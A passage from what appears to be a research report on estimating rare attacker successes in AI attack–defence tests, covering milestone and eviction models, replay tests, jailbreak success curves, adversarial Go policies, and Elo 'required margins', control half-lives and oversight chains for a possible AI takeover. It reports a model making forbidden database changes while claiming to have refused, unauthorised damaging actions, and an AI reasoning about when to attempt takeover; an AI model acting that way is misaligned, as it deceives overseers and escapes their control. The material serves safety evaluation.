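3. The product is then about 0.006%, and a successful run of four can start in at most B − 3 places. Keeping (B − 3) × 0.006% below 1% allows 169 attempts.

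This slightly overcounts the places where a run can start, because a run can't begin in the middle of another one. An exhaustive computer search raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 failures are enough to certify only 10 attempts.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts certified under full reset | Attempts certified if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
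| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

The reset column uses the simple formula. Doubling the failures at each milestone from 10 to 20 allows about 14 times as many attempts under full reset, but only about twice as many if the attacker keeps its progress. The difference grows with longer campaigns. To keep the risk of a four-milestone attack below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million if progress carries over.

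Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that if the attacker has enough attempts to almost certainly get past a checkpoint, failures recorded before that checkpoint add almost nothing to the risk estimate. For rare risks, the most efficient plan splits nearly all the test runs equally among the milestones in the stretches that the attacker would still rarely complete.

### Eviction as a reset

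In an attack–defence contest, a full reset means the defender evicts the attacker after every failed step by cancelling the stolen login, rebuilding the affected machines and closing any backdoors. If the defender only blocks the failed step, the attacker keeps its progress. If the defender clears the server but leaves the stolen login working, the attacker can restart from that checkpoint.

Eviction doesn't have to be perfect to be valuable. Suppose a hypothetical attacker has a 1% chance at each of four milestones and makes 100 attempts, and the defender evicts it completely after some share of its failures:

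| Chance of eviction after each failure | Chance that the attacker completes the attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0.0007% |
| 100% | 0.0001% |

All four defenders are equally good at stopping a single step, so an attacker that had to pass every milestone on the first try would do equally badly against each of them. But over a long campaign, the attacker is about 19,000 times as likely to succeed against the defender that never evicts it as against the one that always does. Evicting the attacker even some of the time provides most of that benefit, provided the evictions are complete and the attacker can't predict them.

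When clean-up is incomplete, a campaign can keep its progress even if the attacker changes. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use the progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved it time and money. They warn that agents could exploit partially repaired systems faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest.

The certified numbers of attempts rest on assumptions that the milestone runs don't test:

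- The attacker can't skip a milestone or use another route.
- A failure really erases what the tester says it erases.
- At no point in the real campaign is the attacker more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before.

The last of these is the most demanding because it rules out both learning and a shared cause. The attackers in Jain and colleagues' multi-round contests learned from each refusal, so they would violate it if testers had measured only their first tries. In an example of a shared cause from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the attacker always passes two milestones in some campaigns and never passes either in others. If the favourable campaigns make up 1% of the total, testing each milestone separately gives a 1% success rate, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%, although the attacker actually completes both in 1% of campaigns.

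Dividing the attack into stages gains nothing without an assumption about how the milestones depend on one another. Without one, the 40 failures count as 40 failed complete attacks, which limits the success probability of one attack to about 9%. If the multiplication is valid, the limit is about 0.006%. The assumption alone therefore adds nearly 1,300 Elo points to the defender's guaranteed lead.

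Testers can check the claim about eviction directly. After a failed attack, they can let the defender finish cleaning up, start a fresh attacker from whatever remains, and compare its success at the next milestones with that of an attacker starting from outside. If the leftovers help, testers should treat the campaign as having kept some of its progress.

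## When rare wins are concentrated in a few scenarios

Take two hypothetical attackers that each win 1% of episodes, so the defender leads both by about 798 Elo points. A scenario here means one version of the environment, with its own network layout, software and starting conditions. The even attacker has a 1% chance in every scenario. The concentrated attacker always wins in 1% of scenarios and never wins in the rest. Their chances depend on how they get to attack:

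| Opportunity | Even attacker | Concentrated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in a random scenario | 1% | 1% |
| One attempt in the best of 100 random scenarios | 1% | 63% |
| 100 attempts in one random scenario | 63% | 1% |
| One attempt in each of 100 random scenarios | 63% | 63% |

The second row gives the expected win probability in the best of 100 scenarios. All scenarios are alike for the even attacker, so choosing among them doesn't help it. The concentrated attacker has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one of the 100 is a certain win. If it can recognise that scenario and wait for it, it goes from 798 points behind the defender to about 95 points ahead.

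Real attackers can often choose when to attack, for instance just after a company installs new software. They still have to recognise a good opportunity, since a concentrated attacker that can't tell scenarios apart wins only 1% of single attempts. Repeated attempts in the same scenario favour the even attacker if they are independent.

A test that runs 1,000 scenarios once each would produce about ten wins for either attacker. Repeating episodes within a scenario makes the average only slightly more precise, but it is the only way to tell these two attackers apart.

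### Replaying the wins

In a replay test, testers take each scenario the attacker won and rerun it many times with fresh random choices. They exclude the original win from the repeat rate, because they picked the scenario for that win and counting it would inflate the rate. A high repeat rate suggests a weakness that the attacker can exploit again, and a low one suggests luck.

Suppose the attacker wins in 10 of 1,000 hypothetical scenarios, and the testers replay each of the ten 20 times:

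| Winning scenarios | Attacker wins in 20 replays |
|---|---|
| One | 10 |
| One | 9 |
| One | 1 |
| Seven | 0 |

Two scenarios clearly contain a repeatable weakness. The other eight wins look mostly like luck, but a scenario with no repeat wins could still have a win probability of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

Eleven replays are enough to distinguish a repeat rate of 5% from one of 50%. If testers call a scenario repeatable when the attacker wins at least 3 of 11, they wrongly flag a 5% scenario 1.5% of the time and miss a 50% scenario 3.3% of the time. If they have many scenarios to classify, testers can use 17 replays and a threshold of 4 wins, which brings both error rates below 1%.

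The pooled repeat rate also shows how concentrated the wins are. Scenarios that favour the attacker are more likely to produce a win in the original test, so they are overrepresented in the replays. The expected repeat rate is:

repeat rate = μ + ρ(1 − μ)

Here μ is the average attacker win probability and ρ is the intraclass correlation between episodes in the same scenario. The even attacker would repeat 1% of its wins, and the concentrated attacker would repeat all of them. In the example, the attacker won 20 of 200 replays, or 10%, so ρ is (0.10 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.09.

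Where possible, testers should also give the attacker the plan from its winning episode and test whether it works again. Suppose the attacker wins 1 of 20 replays when it starts from scratch but 15 of 20 with the old plan. The defender has a serious weakness that this attacker rarely finds, and an attacker that keeps notes or gets the plan from somebody else would win most of the time. If the plan fails, the result is weaker evidence, because the cause may be trivial, such as a changed network address.

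Repeat rates between luck and certainty occur in practice. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured them for AI agents with no attacker involved. Nine language models handled customer-service and IT tasks in a simulated company over 2,128 runs. After each run, software compared the company's database with its starting state to find unauthorised changes that nobody could properly undo.

The highest damage rate for any model on any task was 12 runs in 16. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one of 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs of that task. A single run of it would miss the problem 84% of the time, and testers would need about 18 runs to reduce that chance to below 5%. Across the 13 damaging combinations of model and task in the main development set, a single run missed the problem 80% of the time on average. The figure was 57.5% in a separate set of models, but that set had only five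 damaging combinations, below the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance.

Testers should collect fresh replays because pilot results may not repeat. Qwen3-32B caused damage in 3 of 8 pilot runs of a task, but in only 1 of 16 later runs. Testers should also score replays from the state of the machines rather than from the model's own account. Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while declaring that it had refused.

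Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so the study doesn't show how common such rates are elsewhere. It also can't rule out tasks that fail every time. None of the five damaging combinations in the separate set failed every time, but that result is compatible with up to 45% of such combinations doing so.

### Modelling the spread across scenarios

Most attackers will fall somewhere between the even and concentrated extremes. A common way to describe the spread is to assume that the win probabilities of different scenarios follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). The beta-binomial model then gives the probability of s wins in b episodes of one scenario:

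P(s wins in b episodes) = C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β)

C(b, s) is the number of ways to choose s episodes from b, and B is the beta function, which standard software computes. Testers choose the α and β that make the observed counts across all scenarios most probable.

The table shows what different spreads mean for attackers that all win 1% of episodes on average.

| Spread of win probabilities | ρ | Expected best of 100 scenarios | At least one win in 100 tries at one random scenario |
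|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 63% |
| α = 1, β = 99 | 0.01 | 5% | 50% |
| α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 0.09 | 19% | 22% |
| α = 0.01, β = 0.99 | 0.5 | 50% | 5% |
| All or nothing | 1 | 63% | 1% |

Even a ρ of 0.01, which would be easy to overlook, makes the best of 100 scenarios five times as favourable to the attacker as the average one.

The third spread has the mean and ρ of the replay example, but it doesn't fit the individual counts well. Under that spread, the attacker would win at least 9 of 20 replays in two or more of the ten winning scenarios less than 1% of the time. A better fit would be a model with two groups of scenarios, one with rare, repeatable weaknesses and one where the attacker occasionally gets lucky. Testers who fit only the beta curve could underestimate the upper tail, where an attacker that chooses its scenario gets its wins.

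### Power laws in repeated tries

The scenarios where the attacker is most likely to win determine how quickly the first successes arrive. After many tries, the scenarios where its chance is tiny matter more, because they are the ones still unbeaten.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this to explain a puzzle in tests of language models. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of solving it within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so its chance of failing falls exponentially with k on every problem. Yet the average failure rate over many problems often falls much more slowly, following a power law in which it is roughly proportional to k^−b for large k and some constant b.

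They proved that this happens when the density of success probabilities p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. For a beta distribution, b equals α. They found the expected pattern in data on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts meant to make models break their safety rules. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Repeated tries made it break its rules on every prompt within the sampling budget, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the average, and its success curve rose faster than a power law.

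For the hypothetical attacker with an α of 0.1, the share of scenarios still unbeaten after k tries each shrinks in proportion to k^−0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many tries. This attacker beats about 22% of scenarios within 100 tries each, 37% within 1,000 and 50% within 10,000. The even attacker, which also wins 1% of tries on average, would beat practically all of them within 1,000.

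Such curves are hard to predict from small tests. The usual method plots average success against the number of tries on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that the plotted values aren't independent because they all come from the same samples, and that the power law this line assumes may appear only after far more tries than the test includes.

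They instead fitted a beta-binomial model to the counts and checked its predictions against 10,000 samples per problem. Its predictions were at least as good as those of the older methods for every model, number of tries and sampling budget they tested. They also recommend taking more of the samples from problems with few successes so far, because easy problems provide almost no information about what happens after many tries.

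Their method assumes that each problem's success probability stays fixed from one try to the next. That excludes attackers that learn from failure.

### Forecasting the worst scenario

A tester who has tried only 1,000 scenarios may want to know how favourable the best of 100,000 would be to the attacker. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed the equivalent problem for harmful chatbot answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query in a small set, they measured the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. They then used the largest of these probabilities to forecast the largest in a much bigger set.

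The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the draws themselves look like. Jones and colleagues assumed the type called Gumbel and proceeded as follows:

1. Convert each query's probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
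2. Take the ten highest scores, and plot the logarithm of the share of queries at or above each score against the score itself.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to the share that corresponds to the larger set, such as 1 in 100,000.

The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. In a hypothetical attack–defence test, suppose the fitted line puts the attacker's win probability at 1% in the best of 100 scenarios and 5% in the best of 1,000. The value of −ln p has then fallen from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65, and extending the line gives:

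| Number of scenarios | Attacker win probability in the best one | Defender's lead there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 798 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 512 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 14% | 312 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 28% | 163 |

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared these forecasts with those of a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, so typical queries determine the shape of the tail.

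| | Extreme value forecast | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. But their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, which is a factor of about 50, or about 680 Elo points when the probabilities are small. Some of the remaining forecasts must therefore have been very far off. The low rate of underestimates matters more for safety, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

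The method did much better at forecasting the share of queries with a probability above a set threshold. Its average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal model.

With too few queries, the extreme value method can lose its advantage over the log-normal. When Jones and colleagues used 100 queries to forecast the maximum among 10,000, its average error was 2.15 powers of ten, compared with 2.10 for the log-normal. A line through ten points is sensitive to which queries were sampled, and those ten may not be in the extreme tail. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and the researchers didn't test adaptive attackers.

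Testers running attack–defence tests also have to estimate each scenario's win probability from repeated episodes, whereas Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a fixed answer directly from the model in most of their experiments. Suppose the even attacker, whose true win probability is 1% in every scenario, plays ten episodes in each of 1,000 scenarios. It will win once in about 91 scenarios and more than once in about four, so the ten "best" scenarios will seem to have win probabilities of at least 10%. Testers can avoid this error by using the first episodes only to choose promising scenarios, then estimating their win probabilities from fresh replays.

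In a follow-up, Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed answers with reweighted samples. They reworded harmful queries 25 times each without trying to trick the model, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Seemingly trivial differences between attack scenarios could matter as much. Their estimates from 30% of the reworded queries predicted the worst-case risk among the other 70% well, but that set was only a little more than twice as large.

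### A superhuman Go program with one weakness

Forecasts from randomly drawn scenarios can't account for an attacker that searches for the defender's worst one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture.

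KataGo's search setting is the number of visits, or positions it examines, per move. At 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. That win rate would put the adversary about 623 Elo points ahead. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it loses to amateur players, whom KataGo would beat easily.

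No single rating can describe these results, because ratings assume that the gap in strength between two players can be found by adding up their gaps with a third. If testers had estimated the adversary's strength from its games against amateurs, they would have predicted almost no wins against KataGo. KataGo had been public since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

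KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary then won 0 of 50 games against a later version at 32 visits. By the usual calculation, KataGo was at least 484 points ahead. After further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, which reduced the lead to about 21 points even though KataGo was searching far more.

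Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence. All of them protected well against the original adversary, but new adversaries still won:

| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, against a different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
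| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence training | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, against a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games used a new trick, while the others used variations on capturing a ring. The defences made attacks harder. For example, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But training a successful adversary often took a small fraction of the computation that had gone into the defended program, about 6% for the one that won 91%. Tseng and colleagues conclude that fixed attacks are easy to defend against but that defending against new ones is still an unsolved problem.

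The adversaries trained against a frozen copy of the program and could query its neural network freely, which a network attacker may be unable to do. The original adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not trained against. However, a Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Keeping the defender's details secret may therefore offer limited protection once somebody has found a weakness in a similar system.

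A large rating gap describes only the attackers that took part in the test. An attacker trained against this particular defender could win far more often while remaining weaker at almost everything else. To account for such attackers, testers need to train some against a copy of the defender and report how much computation and how many practice episodes each one used. If none of them wins, the result applies only to attackers with similar resources and training methods.

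## What sparse wins say about the margin a takeover-relevant attack would need

A takeover-relevant attack is one whose success would help an AI system gain lasting control that people could not reverse. Nobody can run such an attack as a test. Testers can only run smaller contests, count the few attacker wins, and work out how much the attacker would have to improve before a stated attack reached a stated chance of success. That distance is the required margin:

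required margin = defender's advantage now − defender's advantage at which the attack reaches the stated probability

For a single-episode attack, the second term is 400 × log10((1 − q)/q), where q is the stated probability that the attack succeeds. The term is 382 points for 10%, zero for 50% and −382 for 90%. It is negative above 50% because the attacker must then be the favourite. The role advantage stays in the calculation because a real attacker has to overcome the defender's position as well as its ability.

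### Three wins in 1,000

Suppose an attacker wins 3 of 1,000 independent episodes. The estimated win probability is 0.3%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%. The defender's estimated advantage is therefore about 1,009 Elo points, with a corresponding interval of 822 to 1,283.

| Stated success probability | Least the attacker must gain | Best estimate | Most the attacker must gain |
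|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 210 | 485 |
| 10% | 440 | 627 | 901 |
| 50% | 822 | 1,009 | 1,283 |
| 90% | 1,204 | 1,390 | 1,665 |

The upper limit on the attacker's win probability gives the least the attacker must gain, and the lower limit gives the most. A claim that an attacker is still far from succeeding should rest on the "least" column. If the attacker had won none of the 1,000 episodes, the "least" column would still have a value (973 points for a 50% chance), but the "most" column would be empty.

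These figures assume the logistic curve. Under the normal curve with Elo's spread, the same three wins imply that the defender is about 777 points ahead, and the attacker needs 415 more points rather than 627 for a 10% chance of winning.

A 50% chance is a strange standard for a catastrophe, though it is a convenient target. Engels and colleagues mention the US limit for nuclear reactors, less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. A defender facing one attack a year would need a 1,600-point lead to meet that standard. The attacker in the example is already about 590 points closer than that.

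The attacker may also have a threshold of its own. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* describes an AI that wants to make paperclips and might attempt a takeover to make more. If it expects to fail and be shut down, it may decide that running its one factory will produce more paperclips than trying. An attacker that reasons this way should attack only if its chance of success exceeds this ratio:

(value of waiting − value of failing) / (value of succeeding − value of failing)

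If failing is worth nothing and succeeding is worth ten times as much as waiting, an AI does better by attacking when its chance of success is above 10%. That threshold rises to 50% if succeeding is worth only twice as much as waiting. An AI with more to gain or less to lose would therefore attack at a greater capability disadvantage.

Some attacks need near-certain success because the victim could retaliate. In a podcast summary covering AI and nuclear war, Luisa Rodriguez reports her guests' view that near-100% certainty in a first strike would remain extremely hard to achieve even with AI, and that a 95% effective strike capability would leave the stakes unchanged. A 99% target would raise the required margin in the example to about 1,807 points.

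### One win in many tries, or many wins at once

Most real attacks involve more than one episode. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists "Attackers Only Need One Success" among the advantages of offence and "Attackers must penetrate all defenses" among those of defence. Both can be true of the same attack, but the first lowers the margin the attacker needs while the second raises it.

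If the attacker makes n independent attempts and needs one win, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is its chance in each attempt. While that chance is small, it is close to n × p, so 100 attempts multiply the odds by about 100, a gain of about 800 points. In the example, 100 attempts raise the attacker's chance from 0.3% to 26%, with a 95% range of 6% to 58%. The exact gain is 826 points, because the approximation is less accurate at 26%.

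If the attacker needs five independent wins in five attempts, its chance is p^5, currently about 1 in 4 trillion. For a 50% chance overall, it must win each episode with probability 0.5^(1/5), or 87%, which requires a 331-point lead over the defender rather than equal ratings.

Here are the required margins for a 50% chance of success in several hypothetical attacks, all based on the same three wins:

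| What the attack needs | Win probability needed per try | Least | Best estimate | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One win in one try | 50% | 822 | 1,009 | 1,283 |
| One win in 10 tries | 6.7% | 364 | 551 | 826 |
| One win in 100 tries | 0.69% | −41 | 146 | 420 |
| Five wins in five tries | 87% | 1,153 | 1,340 | 1,614 |
| Five separate wins, with 100 tries at each | 2.0% | 148 | 335 | 609 |

The negative figure means the attacker may already have a better than even chance. The last row shows how much the rules matter. If the attacker can keep trying at each of five separate defences without losing its earlier wins, it needs only about 335 points, even though getting past all five looks nearly hopeless at 0.3% per try.

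### When repeated tries count in full

The 800 points for 100 attempts assume that failure costs the attacker nothing. Often a failed attempt gives it away. Suppose that each failure has a probability c of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign for good. With no other limit on the number of attempts, its chance of ever winning is:

p / (p + c(1 − p))

If each failed attempt ends the campaign with probability c, the attacker's odds of winning the campaign are exactly 1/c times its odds of winning a single attempt. Being able to retry is therefore equivalent to gaining 400 × log10(1/c) Elo points. The gain is 800 points if one failure in 100 ends the campaign and 400 points if one in ten does. In the latter case, the attacker in the example wins about 2.9% of campaigns. If every failure ends the campaign, the gain is zero. Reliable detection after a failed attack can therefore help a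 defender as much as a large increase in skill.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker less when their outcomes share a cause. Under the beta-binomial model described earlier, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one random network has about a 6.6% chance of winning at least once, compared with 26% if the attempts were independent. The 100 attempts are then equivalent to an advantage of about 550 Elo points over a single attempt.

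A shared cause helps the attacker when an attack needs several wins at once. If one flaw decides all five contests, the attacker's chance of winning all five is 0.3%, the same as its chance of winning one. A tester who assumes the contests are independent will therefore overstate the danger from repeated attempts and understate the danger from joint wins. A takeover would probably involve both repeated attempts and joint wins, so it isn't safe to assume either independence or a shared cause for the whole attack.

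Learning can matter even more than exposure. If the defender gains ten Elo points from studying each failed attempt, the attacker in the example never has more than about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, however many attempts it makes. If the attacker gains ten points per failure instead, that chance reaches 50% within 47 attempts, compared with 231 if neither side learns. The attackers in Jain and colleagues' experiments learned from each refusal, so testers have some reason to worry about the second case.

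### The control half-life

When contests keep happening, the number of attempts grows with time. Engels and colleagues express this as a control half-life. Suppose contests occur at regular intervals of length τ, each has the same probability p of ending human control permanently, and control survives up to now. The probability that it survives a further time t is:

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

The half-life is the time at which this probability reaches 50%:

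half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With a p of 0.3% and one such contest a month, the half-life is 231 months, or about 19 years. Across the 95% range for p, it runs from under 7 years to about 93. If contests happen daily, the central estimate falls to 231 days. Engels and colleagues point out that policy and system design may make these contests much rarer, which would lengthen the half-life even without a better defender.

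The formula assumes that p stays constant, which is unlikely while models are improving. If the attacker gains 100 points a year on the defender, the chance that control has failed reaches 50% after a little over four years instead of 19. The formula also treats any attacker win as the end of human control. Most wins in a test, such as copying a file from a server, would not end it, so before putting the win rate into the formula, a tester has to estimate what share of wins would give the attacker lasting control.

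Engels and colleagues also estimate success rates for oversight by weaker systems. In their scheme, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one, and every step has to succeed. If the final system is 400 general capability points above the first supervisor, they estimate that even the best number of steps gives overall success rates of 9.4% in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate, where a judge who guesses at random already gets 50%. The Debate rate gives a half-life of about one interval, and the others give roughly a third of one. These estimates extend fitted lines beyond the 274-point range of the models tested, so they are more a warning about stronger attackers than a forecast.

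### From points to model generations and years

A required margin of 1,009 points would be easier to interpret if it came with a date. To get one, testers need the slopes that link general capability to attacking and defending skill, as well as the rate at which each side's general capability is rising:

years to close the margin = margin / (attack slope × attacker's yearly gain − defence slope × defender's yearly gain)

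Suppose general capability rises by 200 points a year on both sides:

| Attack slope | Defence slope | Points closed per year | Years to close 1,009 points | Range from the win count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 300 | 3.4 | 2.7 to 4.3 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 40 | 25 | 21 to 32 |
| 1.2 | 1, but nobody updates the defender | 240 | 4.2 | 3.4 to 5.3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −100 | never | never |

All of these slopes are hypothetical. Within each row, uncertainty about the number of wins changes the answer by less than a factor of two, while changing the slopes moves it from about three years to never. Running more episodes would therefore do little to narrow the estimated date. The same calculation works for model generations, using gains per generation instead of yearly gains. If a generation adds 100 points of general capability, the gap in the first row closes by 150 points per generation, so the attacker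 would need about seven generations.

The fitted slopes from the four oversight games favoured the attacker in one game and the guard in three, so even the sign of the denominator depends on the game. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect AI-defended ranges to remain hard as models improve, because attackers and defenders benefit from the same gains. But equal gains in general capability leave the defender's lead unchanged only if the slopes are equal.

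Their own results show how much the slopes may vary. They tested alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own machines. As an attacker, it captured no flags on the simulated company networks and 1 of 27 in a separate lab. As a defender on the same company networks, it protected the flags as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did, which suggests that attacking there depended much more on capability than defending did. On a harder corporate exercise, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus but failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out. The attacker gained control of 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. These exercises had too few runs to fit a slope, but they make it hard to believe that one slope applies everywhere.

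Published trends in attacking skill are measured in units that don't convert to Elo points. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. To convert a doubling into Elo points, testers would need to know how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. AISI says its tasks are too short to show this for the newest models, which already complete nearly all of the longest ones. It also says the trend doesn't show how these skills would translate to defended, real-world systems.

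Even a perfect conversion would apply only to the contest the testers ran. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a "capability-control gap" as the capability of AI minus society's capacity to control it, but stresses that nobody has a calibrated scale for the two. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't make them comparable, and the choice of scales would affect both the size of the gap and how fast it seemed to close. Elo points avoid this problem within a contest, because wins and losses measure both sides at once, but not for a whole society.

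The environment can also limit how much an advantage in intelligence helps. In the simulations of *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), a "superintelligent" agent has 1,000 times the intelligence parameter of a nearly random one. In the hardest digital scenario, its advantage was about 77-fold without constraints and 18-fold after the researchers added chokepoints that the agent had to pass through. In the physical scenario, the advantage fell from 82-fold to 43-fold. In the easiest scenario, it was about twofold regardless of the gap in intelligence. The simulations don't involve real AI systems, but they illustrate why a slope measured in an open network may be too steep for a restricted one.

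### How large an advantage a takeover would need

None of the following discussions of takeover gives a required advantage in Elo points, and they disagree even about the rough level of capability needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts don't agree on what combination or level of capabilities would allow an AI system to escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that this depends on the deployment context and safeguards, including whether the system has access to critical infrastructure. If that is right, no single margin applies to every case, because an AI that already administers a power grid starts from a different position from one that has to break into it.

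Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* distinguishes three things an AI might do: sabotage security or safety research while people are still using it as intended, escape its developer's control, or go on to take over the world. Redwood thinks a takeover would certainly require a very capable AI, since it would have to out-compete humans. It also notes that control techniques might raise the level of capability needed to escape. On this view, an AI would need a much larger margin for a takeover than for the first harmful step.

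Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems would be dangerous even without superintelligence, at roughly human capabilities. One reason to take this seriously is that a system that can run many copies can make many attempts, and 100 independent attempts help an attacker about as much as 800 extra points of skill.

The two views can both be right because they concern different contests. Redwood's point is about an AI competing with humanity as a whole, while a tester's 1,009 points describe a lead over one defender on one network. To connect them, we would need to know which network attacks a takeover requires, in what order, and with how many tries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making the important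 decisions themselves. Passive loss of control needs no attack, so attack–defence episodes can't be used to estimate a margin for it.

### Whether a large margin gives warning

If attackers improve in small steps and testers keep measuring, the testers should get some warning before a large margin closes. In the example, a new attacker has to be about 280 points stronger before 1,000 episodes per attacker reliably show a difference. Its win rate would then be about 1.5%, and it would still need to gain around 730 points to have an even chance in a single episode. If the margin closes by 300 points a year, the testers have more than two years to respond. But if an attacker can try 100 times, a 1.5% win rate gives it a 77% chance of succeeding at least once, so the warning would come too late.

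Defenders may also get warning from the lag between leading models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that this lag was 6 to 10 months on its cyber tests in 2025, and shorter in its July 2026 results. Testing a leading model can therefore show defenders what many attackers will soon be able to do. But AISI measured the lag only for progress up to February 2026, and it cautions that open-weight models may not follow later jumps on the same schedule.

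One reason to think the gap could close abruptly is the pace of recent progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at 8 months. By February, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends. AISI says it can't yet tell whether they mark a new trend. One version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10, with no new model release between them. That is a gain of about 218 Elo points, though ten attempts each are too few to be sure of any gain. A tester who runs one evaluation per named model could miss such a change.

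*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, makes the more general case that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Its reason is that human brains faced limits that AI doesn't, such as the width of the birth canal, whereas giving an AI ten times the computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips. It predicts that weak AIs will mix subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range.

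In the comments on *The Problem*, a reader objected that AIs about as good as people at broad skills such as software engineering and computer security might exist for several years before much stronger ones. The stronger systems would then arrive in a world that already had capable AIs, which the reader thought changed the argument for takeover considerably. A co-author replied that this was a particularly bad place to exaggerate and saw more need for a rewrite, but maintained that the core point might survive it.

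Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues from historical cases that one side can gain a decisive lead even when technology progresses gradually. He presents this as an argument by analogy and, at best, one among many. If he is right, testers could watch the margin shrink year by year without any single result prompting anyone to act.

The evidence suggests that a measured margin provides warning if it is several times larger than the biggest gain between one tested attacker and the next, and if the tests include new checkpoints, better tools and attackers trained against this defender. If the largest gain so far is 300 points, a margin of 1,009 points equals about three such gains, while the 146-point margin in the 100-try campaign is less than one. The warning could still fail because the next gain may be larger than any before it, especially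 if the attacker is still on the lower plateau, where its skill hasn't begun to rise with general capability.

### Premises that episodes cannot test

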